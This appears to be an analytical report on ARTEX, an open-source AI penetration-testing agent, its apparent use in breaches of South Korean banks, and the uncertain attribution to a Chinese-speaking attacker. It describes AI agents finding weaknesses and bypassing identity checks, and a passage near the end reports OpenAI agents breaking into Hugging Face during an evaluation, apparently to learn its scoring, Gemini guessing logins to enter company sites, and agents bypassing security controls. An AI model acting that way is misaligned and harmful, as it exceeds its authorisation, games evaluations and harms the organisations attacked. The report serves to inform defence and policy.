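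Scanners are also poor at finding faults that depend on what a service is for. If a page shows a loan broker another broker's customer, the server has still sent a normal page with no error, so a scanner has little to match against its list. A person who understood the service would see the problem at once, and a language model might see it too.

Websites everywhere use the same underlying protocols and many language models read Korean, so, as 林 explained, a user could give ARTEX instructions in Chinese and point it at Korean services.

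Microsoft found that ARTEX relies on common tools and introduces no new methods of attack, as Markovic (2026) reported in *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework*. Those tools sometimes leave recognisable traces, and an agent that tries every method it has leaves many of them. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit that finds and reports security flaws, counted more than 450,000 requests when an intruder used ARTEX against its helpdesk server in October.

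That volume of traffic should stand out, but anyone watching may have little time to react. The Dutch intruder went from first access to full control of the server in twelve minutes, according to Digital Matters. The intruder also used two previously unknown flaws in the helpdesk software, so installing every available patch would not have been enough.

### The developer's limits on use

The notice on ARTEX's GitHub page warned users against tests on live systems. After the first press reports of the bank breaches, the developer's side added an explicit ban on malicious uses such as unauthorised intrusion and information theft, 정 reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. An earlier ban would probably have made little difference, since breaking into a bank is already a crime.

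The notice also fits poorly with the tool's purpose. The developer said in the closure statement of 8 October that ARTEX was originally meant to help companies and other organisations test their security, The Straits Times reported. Professional testers usually have to examine live systems, with the owner's consent, so the notice, read literally, would forbid much of their work. It makes more sense as an attempt to limit the developer's liability. The October statement also disclaimed responsibility for users who break the law.

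ARTEX's licence contained no such limits, so the notice amounted to a request. The developer had released the code under version 3 of the GNU Affero General Public License, which lets anyone run, change and share a program for any purpose. Its main condition is that anyone who distributes a modified version, or offers one over a network, must make the source code available.

### What closing the source could achieve

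According to the closure statement, the project closed because the tool had been misused, and there would be no further public versions or maintenance. The statement did not name the South Korean banks. It is unclear whether the owner deleted the original code or made it private, because GitHub shows visitors the same "not found" page in both cases.

Chinese technology experts told the news agency AFP that the closure would make things harder for new users but would have little effect on programs already in use, iNews24 reported. Both claims seem right. Newcomers can no longer get the current version from one well-known page, and people with old copies must now fix any faults themselves. But the developer cannot remove copies from other people's computers, or revoke the licence's permissions for anyone who keeps to its conditions.

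Ending the updates limits ARTEX less than it would limit an ordinary program, because much of the tool's ability comes from the back-end model, which other companies keep improving. Someone with a copy from September can connect it to a model released the following year, and the same code may then perform better than it did when the developer was maintaining it.

Sources disagree on how many times GitHub users had forked, or copied, the ARTEX code by October. 虎嗅网's *当黑客也开始“有问题问AI* (2026) put the number of forks in the hundreds, while Wiz put it at more than 12,000, according to Digital Matters. Hundreds is more plausible, because projects on GitHub normally have more stars, or bookmarks, than forks, and Censys estimated that ARTEX had at most 2,000 stars.

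A smaller number of people went on to develop or rename their copies. By 21 October, a South Korean newspaper and the security company AhnLab had identified at least 50 copies and variants, five of them in Korean, as 최 (2026) wrote in *[단독] 원본 막아도 복제·변종 50개 확산…中 AI 해킹도구 '아르텍스' 한국어판까지 등장*. Some had extra attack functions, while others were for legitimate research. At that date, AhnLab had not confirmed a successful attack with any variant. According to 林, the creator of one Korean version wanted to strengthen defences and included rules for detecting traces of ARTEX in network traffic and activity logs.

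*ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that Censys found 1,465 host computers running ARTEX installations that anyone could reach over the internet, nearly a month after the closure. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, at least a tenth of them were also running other malicious tools, which would be roughly 150 hosts. This is a minimum for criminal use, since an attacker may keep other tools elsewhere. The remaining hosts probably belong to students, researchers and professional testers as well as attackers, and the scan could not detect installations kept off the public internet.

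Attacks with ARTEX also continued after the closure. The VAPOR PANDA activity that CrowdStrike observed began nine days later. On 13 November the FBI warned that forks, archived copies and a paid edition were still circulating and being used against organisations in finance, government and other sectors.

The loss of an official source created a new danger for ARTEX's users. A ready-made package of ARTEX on a public software registry contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of any computer that ran it. An honest tester who installed the package could expose a client's weaknesses to a stranger. YAC News, citing a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that people had downloaded the package about 9,000 times and that 62 internet-facing installations were running it in early November. The Alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor.

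In November, after the closure, the Chinese cybersecurity company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling access to a version called ARTEX Pro, according to Markovic, who added that Microsoft does not link the company to the attacks. The developer's statement had ruled out further releases to the public, but not a commercial one.

### Earlier tools of the same kind

ARTEX entered a crowded field. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security software, has examined more than 39 open-source AI agents for penetration testing.

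One of the best known is PentestGPT, whose original version Gelei Deng and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026) reports that the current version uses Claude Code or OpenAI's coding agent Codex to survey a target, exploit a weakness and write up the result without a person approving the steps. PentAGI, another open-source project, divides the work among agents much as ARTEX does. According to Help Net Security's *PentAGI*, one agent coordinates three specialist agents that research the target, plan the attack and run the commands.

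Criminals had also misused at least one of these tools. *누구나 내려받는 '침투테스트 AI'…악용 땐 공격무기 돌변* (박, 2026) reported a case from Cisco Talos, the research group of the US technology company Cisco. A Chinese-speaking hacking group had installed PentestGPT on a server it used to control its attacks and connected it to Anthropic's Claude Opus models. The group used the agent to scan and attack web servers, and then to collect information about accounts, networks and operating systems on the machines it had entered. Attackers used PentestGPT even though it came from academic research, and ARTEX's Chinese origin is not what made it attractive to them.

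ThreatBook has also replaced the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI, an earlier AI tool for penetration testing, with a Pro version. CyberStrikeAI drew the same criticism that ARTEX now faces. David Shipley of Beauceron Security, a Canadian security company, said it was irresponsible to release such a sophisticated tool as open source when it could do real harm.

### Should developers publish such tools?

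The main argument for publication is cost. A service that changes between annual tests can go untested for months, but an agent could check it every week.

There is good evidence that agents can do useful work of this kind. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested ten professionals, six existing agents and a new agent called ARTEMIS on a university network of about 8,000 computers. ARTEMIS, which has no connection with ARTEX, came second overall, behind one professional. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82 per cent of its submissions were valid, which implies about two false reports. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional, according to the project page *ARTEMIS*. The study covered one network and did not test ARTEX, but it shows why a small firm might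 want such a tool.

Because the code is open, defenders can also run the tool, see what traces it leaves, and write rules to detect it. This is much harder with a program that only criminals have.

But attackers get the same savings, and they can immediately use a single weakness that works, while a bank has to confirm every weakness and repair it without disrupting its services. South Korean banks already had a backlog of known weaknesses, and cheaper testing would mostly make it longer.

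Small firms have more to gain from free testing tools because they can rarely afford much testing, but they are also more exposed to attack. 虎嗅网 argued that AI makes it worthwhile to attack small companies that criminals would once have ignored. Free tools help a small company only if it has someone with the time and knowledge to run them and fix the flaws they find.

ARTEX seems to have saved attackers work. Within two weeks of the closure, Microsoft had tied it to a China-linked group's campaign against hundreds of organisations, as Arghire (2026) reported in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*. By November, Microsoft had seen both state-sponsored and financially motivated groups using it. Groups able to build their own tools would have had little reason to adopt ARTEX unless it was convenient. Defenders of publication can fairly reply that ARTEX introduced no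 new techniques and that attackers had dozens of similar tools to choose from. Without it, the intruder at the Korean banks might have used PentestGPT or a general coding agent.

Selling a tool only to selected customers is a possible compromise, since the seller can ask who they are and which systems they have permission to test. Charging money is not enough to keep criminals out. The FBI's November alert, which does not name the seller, lists a paid edition of ARTEX among the versions that attackers were using.

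## How much of the attack did AI carry out?

AI agents probably did most of the work of finding weak points and breaking in. A person decided to attack South Korea's financial sector, ran the servers and looked for somewhere to sell the data. The best evidence for this comes from files on the attacker's servers, which show much more about the tools than about what happened inside any one bank.

Before CrowdStrike found those files, the main evidence that AI was used was the speed of the attacks and the title of a web page. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the security news site BleepingComputer, describes a page on one of the attack servers whose title contained Chinese words associated with ARTEX. The title suggested that somebody had installed the tool on that server, but it didn't show what the tool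 had done.

### The models behind ARTEX and Claude Code

CrowdStrike found files on two servers. One ran ARTEX and held a Claude Code document with instructions in Chinese for a language model on how to conduct penetration tests, Coker reported. The document contained the address of the second server, in Hong Kong. Publicly accessible folders on that server held Claude Code session histories, ARTEX settings and Claude memory files, which carry notes from one session to the next.

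ARTEX's main back-end model was DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker ran additional Claude Code sessions on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Claude Code can run on other companies' models, and Claude did none of the reasoning in those sessions.

The word "additional" implies that there were other sessions, but BleepingComputer's report does not identify which model they used, as Bot Mutiny pointed out. Claude is a reasonable guess because it is the program's usual model and, according to Claims Journal, CrowdStrike named it among the models the attacker had used.

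Other attackers had already combined Claude Code with DeepSeek. Gurucul's *Suspected Chinese Operators Target Government and Financial Systems in Four Countries* (2026) describes an espionage campaign in which Claude Code managed the execution of attacks. A larger DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, helped with reasoning and developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security weakness.

### The requests to Claude

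The attacker asked Claude about marketplaces and Telegram groups that sell stolen Korean data, and in one session asked for a résumé for a security researcher, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). These requests were about money and a job rather than intrusion. "Claude" may also loosely refer to Claude Code here, in which case another model could have answered.

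Claude Code may still have been used in the break-ins. The instructions for penetration tests were in a Claude Code document, so the attacker presumably meant to use the program for them. Coker wrote that the attacker had "primarily" used ARTEX to discover weaknesses and compromise services, so the attacker may also have used another tool. But news reports of CrowdStrike's findings give no example of the Claude model itself breaking into a bank.

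### What the person did and what the AI did

In the table below, "documented" means CrowdStrike reported the point, either from the attacker's files or in interviews about them. "Inferred" means the point fits the known facts but nobody has confirmed it.

| Step | The person | The AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Aimed the campaign at South Korean finance | May have picked individual firms | Overall aim documented; choice of each firm unknown |
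| Finding weaknesses | Supplied written instructions | ARTEX searched for weaknesses | Documented for the campaign; unknown for most firms |
| Breaking in | May have approved or corrected some steps | ARTEX compromised some services, and AI tools carried out SQL injection | AI's part documented for the campaign; the person's part unknown |
| Taking data | May have decided what to take | Probably wrote or ran the program that collected the records | Inferred |
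| Seeking buyers | Asked where to sell Korean data | Received the request | Request documented; any sale unknown |

CrowdStrike described two compromised systems, a loan-broker service at one bank and a mobile work system for employees at another. These descriptions match Shinhan and KB Kookmin, so the evidence of AI's role is strongest for those two banks. SecurityLab, a Russian security site, wrote in *Нейросети научились взламывать банки?* (2026) that the files show active use of AI but do not prove that ARTEX carried out every stage of every break-in by itself. It also wrote that a human set the targets, worked with Claude Code and managed the servers.

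To set the targets, the attacker may have typed in a list of banks or asked an AI agent to find financial firms with exposed services. Agents can do this kind of search. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic AI for Hacking... 80% of Attack 'Automated'* mentions an earlier case, detected by the security company Volexity, in which attackers used AI tools to automate target selection.

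Taking the data probably needed the least intelligence. Shinhan's intruder collected the records of 25,729 customers through repeated look-ups. At one customer per second, this would take a short program with no AI in it a little over seven hours. Either an AI agent or a student could have written that program.

The largest gap in what is known is how closely the attacker directed the break-ins. The attacker could have given one instruction in the evening and read the results the next morning, leaving most decisions to the agents, or could have checked every step and used the agents more as tools. Session histories normally keep the user's messages and the program's actions in order, so CrowdStrike or the police may be able to tell which description fits better. News reports of the findings do not include how many messages the attacker sent or the time between them.

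### Did AI supply all the skill?

Moon asked CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers what exactly AI had enabled the relatively unskilled attacker to do. "All of it," Meyers replied. He then said more cautiously that AI had done a lot of the things that previously required human skill, such as finding weaknesses in websites.

The cautious version has better support. Meyers had already judged at a briefing on 8 October that the attacker was not highly skilled, according to *크라우드스트라이크 "알려진 AI해킹 빙산 일각...6개 에이전트 추적"* (방, 2026). The exposed folders fit that judgement, since it was careless to leave records of bank break-ins and a request for a résumé where any visitor could read them.

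But some people who are good at breaking into websites are bad at covering their tracks. The résumé was for a security researcher, and if it described the attacker truthfully, the attacker had at least some relevant background. The attacker also had to obtain two servers, install ARTEX and connect it to a model. None of this is very difficult, and AI could have helped with it, but it makes the claim that AI did "all of it" hard to accept literally.

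At the October briefing, Meyers also said that there was nothing really new in AI attacks, because attackers were using familiar techniques and agents were only adding speed and volume. This is compatible with his later claim about skill, because an agent can let a beginner use a technique that previously only specialists knew, even if they had known it for decades.

Meyers told Moon that AI had given the attacker the ability to carry out the attacks, but that they succeeded because the systems had poor security. If so, AI may not have needed to supply much skill, and the breaches are weak evidence of how capable the attacker or the tools were. The published evidence cannot rule out that the same person could have broken into at least one of the firms without AI, using a free scanner and enough time.

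Meyers also has a commercial interest in the subject. He told 방 that he had come to South Korea to expand CrowdStrike's presence there, and in the same interview he promoted the company's new products for detecting misbehaving AI. That is a good reason to treat his most sweeping phrase with caution, but not to doubt that the files exist.

In July, two months before the breaches, South Korean financial firms were already deploying AI-powered security tools, partly to find their own weaknesses in advance, according to The Korea Times' *Banks scramble to respond to autonomous AI hacking threats* (2026). The banks therefore had the same kind of technology as an attacker with an AI agent, but the attacker may have used it on systems that the banks had not examined.

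### What the speed of the attacks shows

Lim Jong-in of Korea University considered it highly likely that the attacker had used AI, because of the campaign's speed. He told Lee that human hackers would need "weeks, if not months" to plan and carry out attacks on this scale.

The files that CrowdStrike described the same day confirm that he was right about that. But the speed is weaker evidence than it looks.

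The public dates mostly show when firms noticed or disclosed an intrusion, not when the attacker began preparing it. The lending platforms PFCT and Mouda reported intrusions on 27 September, and about ten days later, by 7 October, five banks had disclosed leaks. But ARTEX had been available for two months by then, and an attacker could have spent much of that time quietly surveying the firms. The searches that regulators ordered may also have uncovered older intrusions at the same time.

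Lim's comparison also depends on how many people were involved, since five people can examine five banks at once. Lee reported that on 8 October the police were still considering both an individual and an organised group. A group would have needed less help from AI than an individual to attack the banks at that pace.

Ordinary automation could have done a good deal of the work as well:

- A conventional scanner can survey the internet-facing systems of many firms within days, without a language model.
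- Free programs that find and exploit SQL injection automatically have existed since the 2000s, so AI was not necessary for fast attacks of that kind.
- Credential stuffing, which early reports suspected, is normally automated and needs no reasoning.
- A simple program can collect records once it has access to a page that returns them.

The Shinhan break-in is better evidence of AI involvement. Herald Economy reports that the attacker studied how the loan-broker service worked before bypassing its identity check. A scanner probably could not have understood the service, which suggests that a person or an AI agent did. One person could do this at one bank in a few days, but doing it at several banks, each with a different supporting system, in little more than a week would be much harder without help.

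Even that argument holds only if the systems had different faults. Regulators found that missing or weak authentication was among the main deficiencies across the sector, and if the same mistake left all the systems open, a single method might have worked repeatedly. Investigators have not published enough detail about each bank to show whether the faults were the same.

No timed record of the intrusions is public for any of the South Korean firms. Such a record would be much better evidence than the dates of press releases. One exists for the twelve-minute ARTEX attack in the Netherlands, but that intruder got in through different software.

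### Comparison with an AI-run espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which Chinese hackers had used Claude and AI had carried out about 80 per cent of the attack. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said the hackers could start an attack practically at the push of a button. After that, they did little more than tell Claude to continue or ask whether it was sure about something odd, according to The Asia Business Daily.

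The South Korean campaign may have been just as automated, but nobody has published a comparable percentage for it. Anthropic was also better placed to make an estimate, because it ran the model and could see what the hackers asked and what Claude did in reply. CrowdStrike had the files that one careless attacker left on two servers, which may not record all of the work.

Even if AI carried out 80 per cent of an attack, a human may have made every important decision. A person's one-sentence instruction to copy a customer database matters more than the thousand requests an agent then sends to the website, although those requests account for nearly all of the actions.

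Criminals had used coding agents for profit even earlier. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a case in which cybercriminals used them to expand an operation that stole data and demanded payment. The person behind the South Korean breaches followed this known pattern more than a year later, with a ready-made tool.

### Agents that nobody told to attack

No human attacker directed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health system. The Hugging Face attack took place during a security evaluation. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation was scored. In a test in May, Google's Gemini guessed login details and entered the websites of three real companies, according to Bot Mutiny. Google said the model had stopped each time and that the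 episode was not misalignment, meaning the model had not been pursuing its own aims against its developer's wishes.

These agents were more autonomous than ARTEX appears to have been in South Korea, because nobody had asked them to break into those particular systems. In the bank breaches, the attacker wanted to get in and ARTEX's agents helped. Better training might stop a model from breaking into a company on its own initiative, but a person who wants to break into a bank's systems can look for a model that will co-operate.

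CrowdStrike has also seen agents get around security controls inside its customers' own systems while trying to complete ordinary tasks, so a bank that finds an agent bypassing a control cannot assume that an outside attacker sent it. Meyers told 방 that, over six months, these agents set off 2.5 times as many detections as people did. That does not mean agents are 2.5 times as likely to misbehave, because a detection is only an alert and agents can perform far more actions per hour than people.

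### Was this the first such case in finance?

Smalley wrote on 6 October that the breaches were the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. This is doubtful, mainly because of the espionage campaign that paired Claude Code with DeepSeek. The security company Hunt.io found that campaign in June, and Gurucul described it on 15 July, more than two months before Shinhan reported its breach.

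Accounts of that campaign differ on how far the attackers got. The security company Deepwatch said they were exploiting government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. TheNote's *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* says only that the attacks breached government systems and "targeted" financial firms. Smalley's statement is wrong if Deepwatch is right about the financial systems, but it may be literally true if the attackers tried to exploit them and failed.

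The South Korean case is the first publicly known one in which several financial firms confirmed thefts of customer data and investigators tied the campaign to AI agents. There may well be earlier cases that nobody has made public. Meyers said CrowdStrike was tracking at least six groups that attack with AI agents, and that the groups' members use languages including Chinese, Russian, Indonesian and Spanish. The company had found twice as many groups in the latest three months as in the three months before, and Meyers thought there were many more it had not found.

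### The model companies and resold access

Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment from Reuters, Claims Journal reported, and BleepingComputer's article included no response from the company either. Reuters published no statements from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI or xAI, the developer of Grok, but it did not report asking them for comment, so this does not show that they refused. ARTEX's developer responded by closing the project.

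Anthropic's name appears in almost every report, but its model's part in the attacks remains unclear. If any sessions ran on Claude, Anthropic may have records of the requests and could ban the account. When a user connects Claude Code to another company's model, the requests go to that company or to whoever supplies access to its model. Anthropic may then see little of the activity and have no model access to cut off.

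Resold access makes attackers even harder to identify and block. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, a business that passes customers' requests to one or more models. The model's developer may not know who those customers are. If the developer blocks the reseller's account, it also cuts off the reseller's honest customers, and the attacker can move to another supplier.

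A reseller can also make the technical evidence less certain, because it could advertise one model and supply a cheaper one, and customers cannot easily tell the difference. There is no sign that this happened here, but the model names in the attacker's settings are evidence only of what the attacker ordered. The reseller may have logs and payment records that could help investigators confirm which model was used and who paid for it.

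## Who was behind the breaches, and was it one attacker?

The best public evidence points to a Chinese speaker who wanted money and, less firmly, to a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China. One attacker probably broke into several of the large banks, but it is unclear whether the same attacker hit all 16 firms on the FSC's October list. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 8 October that the South Korean authorities had not identified anyone and that nobody had named or charged a suspect.

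### From an ARTEX server to a résumé

CrowdStrike started from an internet address it had linked to the attacks. The server there ran ARTEX, which CrowdStrike thought the attacker had likely used against South Korean financial firms, according to The Korea Times. Because ARTEX also has legitimate users, the address's link to the attacks matters more than the presence of ARTEX on the server.

A document on this server contained the address of a second server, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike judged to be the attacker's main base. Because of that link, and because both servers held ARTEX material, the same person or group very probably controlled both. The Hong Kong location is much weaker evidence of who the attacker was, because people anywhere can rent a server there.

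The session records in the Hong Kong server's open folders connect it to the banks. According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), BleepingComputer reported that the targets in the records overlapped with those already named in the press, which allowed a high-confidence link to the breaches. This is the best-supported step in the attribution. The evidence would be stronger if the records were older than the press reports, and investigators may be able to check this from the timestamps.

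In one session, the user asked for a security researcher's résumé and gave an age, a university and a location in Guangdong. Most people who ask for a résumé want one for themselves, which suggests that the details describe the attacker.

But a chain of likely steps can still lead to an uncertain conclusion. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the Hong Kong records belong to the bank attacker, a 90 per cent chance that this attacker, rather than someone else with access to the server, typed the résumé request, and a 70 per cent chance that the personal details are genuine. The chance that all three are true is:

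0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.57

These percentages are invented, but they show how CrowdStrike could be right to call each step likely and still be far from certain about the person.

### What "moderate confidence" covers

CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money. In intelligence work, "moderate confidence" usually means that the evidence is credible and the conclusion plausible, but there is too little corroboration for a firmer judgement. The assessment would still hold if the résumé were fake, or if the 26-year-old were innocent or did not exist.

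Claims Journal quotes two reasons, the Chinese-language prompts and the choice of ARTEX. The prompts are the stronger evidence, but how strong depends on which prompts CrowdStrike meant. An attacker who reads no Chinese could copy Chinese instructions for penetration tests from the internet and give them to a language model. Messages that the attacker typed in Chinese during a session would be much better evidence.

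Neither reason has anything to do with money. The evidence of a financial motive is in the attacker's requests to Claude.

### Did the attacker have a plan to profit?

The attacker asked where to sell Korean data, but BleepingComputer found no specific plan to make money in the records, according to Bot Mutiny's account of its report.

The two findings are compatible if the attacker stole the data before looking for a buyer. An experienced data thief would already know where to sell it and would have little need to ask a chatbot.

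The attacker's most likely motive was money, although the attacker seems to have had little idea how to get it. Judging by the résumé, another possible motive was to gain practice or a reputation in the security business. But someone who only wanted to prove that Shinhan's service had a flaw could have stopped after a few records, and the attacker took more than 25,000.

### The 26-year-old in Guangdong

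Claims Journal and Coker wrote that CrowdStrike thought the personal details likely belonged to the attacker, while Stanciuc wrote that the company could not firmly link them to the attacker. Both accounts can be true, but a headline about a 26-year-old suspect leaves out the uncertainty.

The details also conflict. Lee reported that the user first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19, and later gave the age as 26. The user may have been a 19-year-old who added seven years to look better qualified for a job, or may have been inventing a person or writing the résumé for somebody else. If several people shared the server, the résumé could belong to one who took no part in the break-ins.

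A planted false trail seems less likely. Someone trying to frame a stranger would presumably have kept the age consistent and would have had to rely on investigators finding the right folder.

Reuters called a phone number that CrowdStrike had published, and the man who answered said he had no knowledge of the matter. His denial is weak evidence, because he would probably have said the same thing whether or not he was involved. The number may also have had no connection to the attacker, in which case CrowdStrike has publicly linked a stranger to an international crime.

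The attacker's level of skill does not narrow the search much either. *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike thought the suspect probably could not have carried out the campaign without AI. If so, many people could have done it. Investigators often recognise experienced groups by their custom malware or unusual methods. ARTEX uses common tools and chooses many of the steps, so two unrelated attackers who use it may leave very similar traces.

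### China's response

China's foreign ministry replied that it was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking. It neither accepted nor disputed CrowdStrike's findings, and it did not say whether Chinese police would look for the person described in the résumé. South Korean police could not arrest that person in Guangdong without China's help.

Lim Jong-in points out that anyone in the world can download Chinese AI models. The same is true of ARTEX, so the tool alone doesn't show who was behind the breaches. His point is weaker against CrowdStrike's whole case, which also includes the Chinese-language prompts and the résumé. But those are evidence about an individual, and a Chinese speaker may live in Singapore or Seoul.

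### The police investigation and the internet addresses

Police announced their investigation on 6 October, as The Korea Times' *Police launch probe into recent cyber attacks at financial firms* (2026) reported. It then covered seven firms, according to Stanciuc. Two days later, police had still not decided whether they were looking for an individual or an organised group.

By then the police had identified 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, and they said the attacker had used most of them to hide the real origin. On 6 October, Smalley had reported 33 addresses, a figure from the financial authorities. The police and the financial authorities may have been counting different incidents, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that the police had ruled out five addresses.

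Neither figure shows how many attackers there were. One person could have used all 28 addresses by sending traffic through rented servers or a virtual private network (VPN), which passes on its users' traffic under its own addresses. Unrelated people who use the same VPN can also appear under a single address. The police warned that an address alone cannot establish where an attacker is.

The companies behind the addresses may be more useful to the police, because a business that rents out servers usually has its customers' payment details and login times. Some of those records may be false, since criminals can pay with cryptocurrency or a stolen card, but the same false name on several servers would still help show that one customer had rented them.

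### Did one attacker hit all 16 firms?

One attacker probably hit several of the large banks. CrowdStrike's descriptions of two compromised systems match Shinhan and KB Kookmin, and the targets in the session records overlap with the known victims. The community credit cooperatives' federation, which the FSC later added to its list, also detected an access attempt from the same address that Shinhan's attacker used.

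Coker goes further and writes that CrowdStrike linked "all the attacks" to the same address. That cannot include the attacks on all 16 firms, because CrowdStrike published its findings a week before the FSC added the last five to its list. CrowdStrike also stressed that the number of affected organisations was unconfirmed. On 14 October the FSC was still investigating whether one attacker was behind every case.

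The search for victims may have made the cases look more alike than they were. Regulators gave firms the attacker's known addresses and told them to check their systems. Such a check is good at finding more break-ins by the same attacker, but it can also uncover unrelated ones. The FSC's list did not separate firms that had found a known address from firms that had found something else.

The dates also leave it unclear whether one attacker was responsible. Coker dates the campaign from late September to early October, but the second break-in at OK Savings Bank took place on the morning of 15 October, eight days after CrowdStrike published its account of the attacker's servers. An attacker who followed the news would have had good reason to stop, or at least to move to new servers.

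By 9 October, two South Korean megachurches were also investigating attacks that may have involved AI tools, The Straits Times reported. If the bank attacker was responsible, the campaign was wider than the name "South Korean finance" suggests. If someone else was responsible and used AI, at least two attackers were using it against South Korean organisations at about the same time, and either could have broken into some of the 16 firms.

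Investigators could settle much of the question of whether one attacker was responsible by comparing the session records from Hong Kong with each firm's own logs. If the attacker's records contain a request to a bank's website and the bank's server logged the same request at the same second, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If a firm's logs show no match, its case would remain unresolved, because the attacker may have deleted some sessions or run them on another server.

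### ARTEX on a server aimed at Japanese companies

Japanese companies reported a wave of breaches in the same weeks. The Japanese security company GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae had judged from logs that AI was probably behind attacks on Japanese companies. GMO (2026) reported in *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* on 19 October that it then investigated the infrastructure used in the attacks and found ARTEX.

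The infrastructure that GMO examined was aimed almost entirely at Japan. Its targets included about 20 Japanese companies, nine of which had websites in the same industry. After comparing this with CrowdStrike's findings, GMO concluded that the attackers chose one country and industry at a time and prepared a separate server for each campaign. It searched for more servers based on that theory and found six, all of which used AI to attack mainly Japanese companies. One mainly targeted insurance and finance, while others targeted online shops, education companies and sellers of digital gifts. GMO confirmed the use of ARTEX in the first investigation, but said only that the six later servers used AI.

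Eight of the companies that GMO identified as targets had already announced data leaks in September or October. GMO did not name them, but RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, reported that they were in retail, logistics and finance. Daiwa Securities, SoftBank and the convenience store chain Lawson also suffered cyber incidents around that time, but they are not necessarily among the eight.

GMO took the eight leaks as a sign that one group had caused several of them, but its published evidence does not establish this. A company on one attacker's list of targets may have lost its data to another attacker, especially when incidents are as common as they were in Japan, which recorded 86 in September alone. Several people could also have set up similar servers by following the same instructions.

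The connection with South Korea is even weaker. GMO presumed that the attackers were using the same method against both countries, based on the use of ARTEX and the narrow choice of targets. It did not report a server, an account or a set of written instructions shared by both campaigns. It gave its findings to law enforcement and was still investigating whether the attackers had targeted other countries.

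GMO's theory also makes it harder to confirm that the same attacker was active in both countries. If the attackers use a new server for every campaign, investigators should not expect to find the same server in both places. They would need to find something an attacker reuses across servers, such as an account with a model reseller or a distinctive instruction document.

Separate attackers could plausibly account for the timing of the breaches. Nobuo Miwa, president of the Tokyo security company S&J, thinks AI has largely removed the language barrier that used to hinder foreign hackers. If he is right, many of them became able to attack Japanese and Korean companies at about the same time. ARTEX had been freely available since late July, so some of them may well have chosen it.

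### Why a shared tool does not prove a shared attacker

Because ARTEX is publicly available, its use in two attacks is only weak evidence that the same attacker carried out both. Censys's scan found roughly 150 hosts that ran other malicious tools alongside ARTEX. Even if each criminal had ten of those hosts, there would be about 15 criminals, although there may have been fewer in September.

The espionage group VAPOR PANDA shows why ARTEX can be a misleading clue to an attacker's identity. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations after breaking in, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). The group had been operating since 2021, long before ARTEX existed, and CrowdStrike thought it had probably adopted the tool to gain more access in less time, according to KIberblick's *ARTEX: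 Spionage mit KI-Agenten auf DeepSeek* (2026).

| | South Korean financial firms | Japanese companies | VAPOR PANDA's targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main report | CrowdStrike, 7 October | GMO, 19 October | CrowdStrike, 29 October |
| Known period | Late September to early October | Leaks announced in September and October | Eleven days from 17 October |
| Known extent | 16 firms on the FSC's list, not all tied to one attacker | About 20 targets in the first investigation; eight leaks among all identified targets | More than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries |
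| Apparent motive | Money | Not stated by GMO | Espionage |
| Attacker | Unknown, probably a Chinese speaker | Unknown; GMO infers one group | A known group linked to China |

CrowdStrike attributed only the espionage campaign to a named group, VAPOR PANDA. Both VAPOR PANDA and the bank attacker used ARTEX with DeepSeek, and VAPOR PANDA's targets included US financial companies. These similarities alone might have led an investigator to blame one attacker for both campaigns.

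A list of people who visited ARTEX's official page would not identify every user, because copies of the tool were still circulating after The Straits Times reported that the page was gone.

The bank attacker could still have breached a firm that has no traces of ARTEX. The attacker also had Claude Code, and could have used ARTEX on one firm and a different tool on another the same evening.

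## How did South Korean authorities respond?

Regulators ordered security checks and warned customers within a week of Shinhan Bank's report. Most of the tougher penalties and permanent rule changes were still proposals in early December.

The authorities had expected such attacks. On 9 September, three weeks before Shinhan's report, the FSS called in financial firms' security chiefs and asked them to prepare for AI-assisted hacking, according to Financial News' *Prepare for AI Hacking Threats* (2026). But FSC Chairman Lee Eog-weon admitted to parliament on 8 October that "even in some very basic areas, our response has been inadequate", according to Lee's report.

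### Inspections and orders to firms

The FSS began its emergency inspection at Shinhan on 1 October. Reports of the regulators' later announcements include no findings from the inspection, so most of what is known about the break-in still comes from the bank, the press and CrowdStrike.

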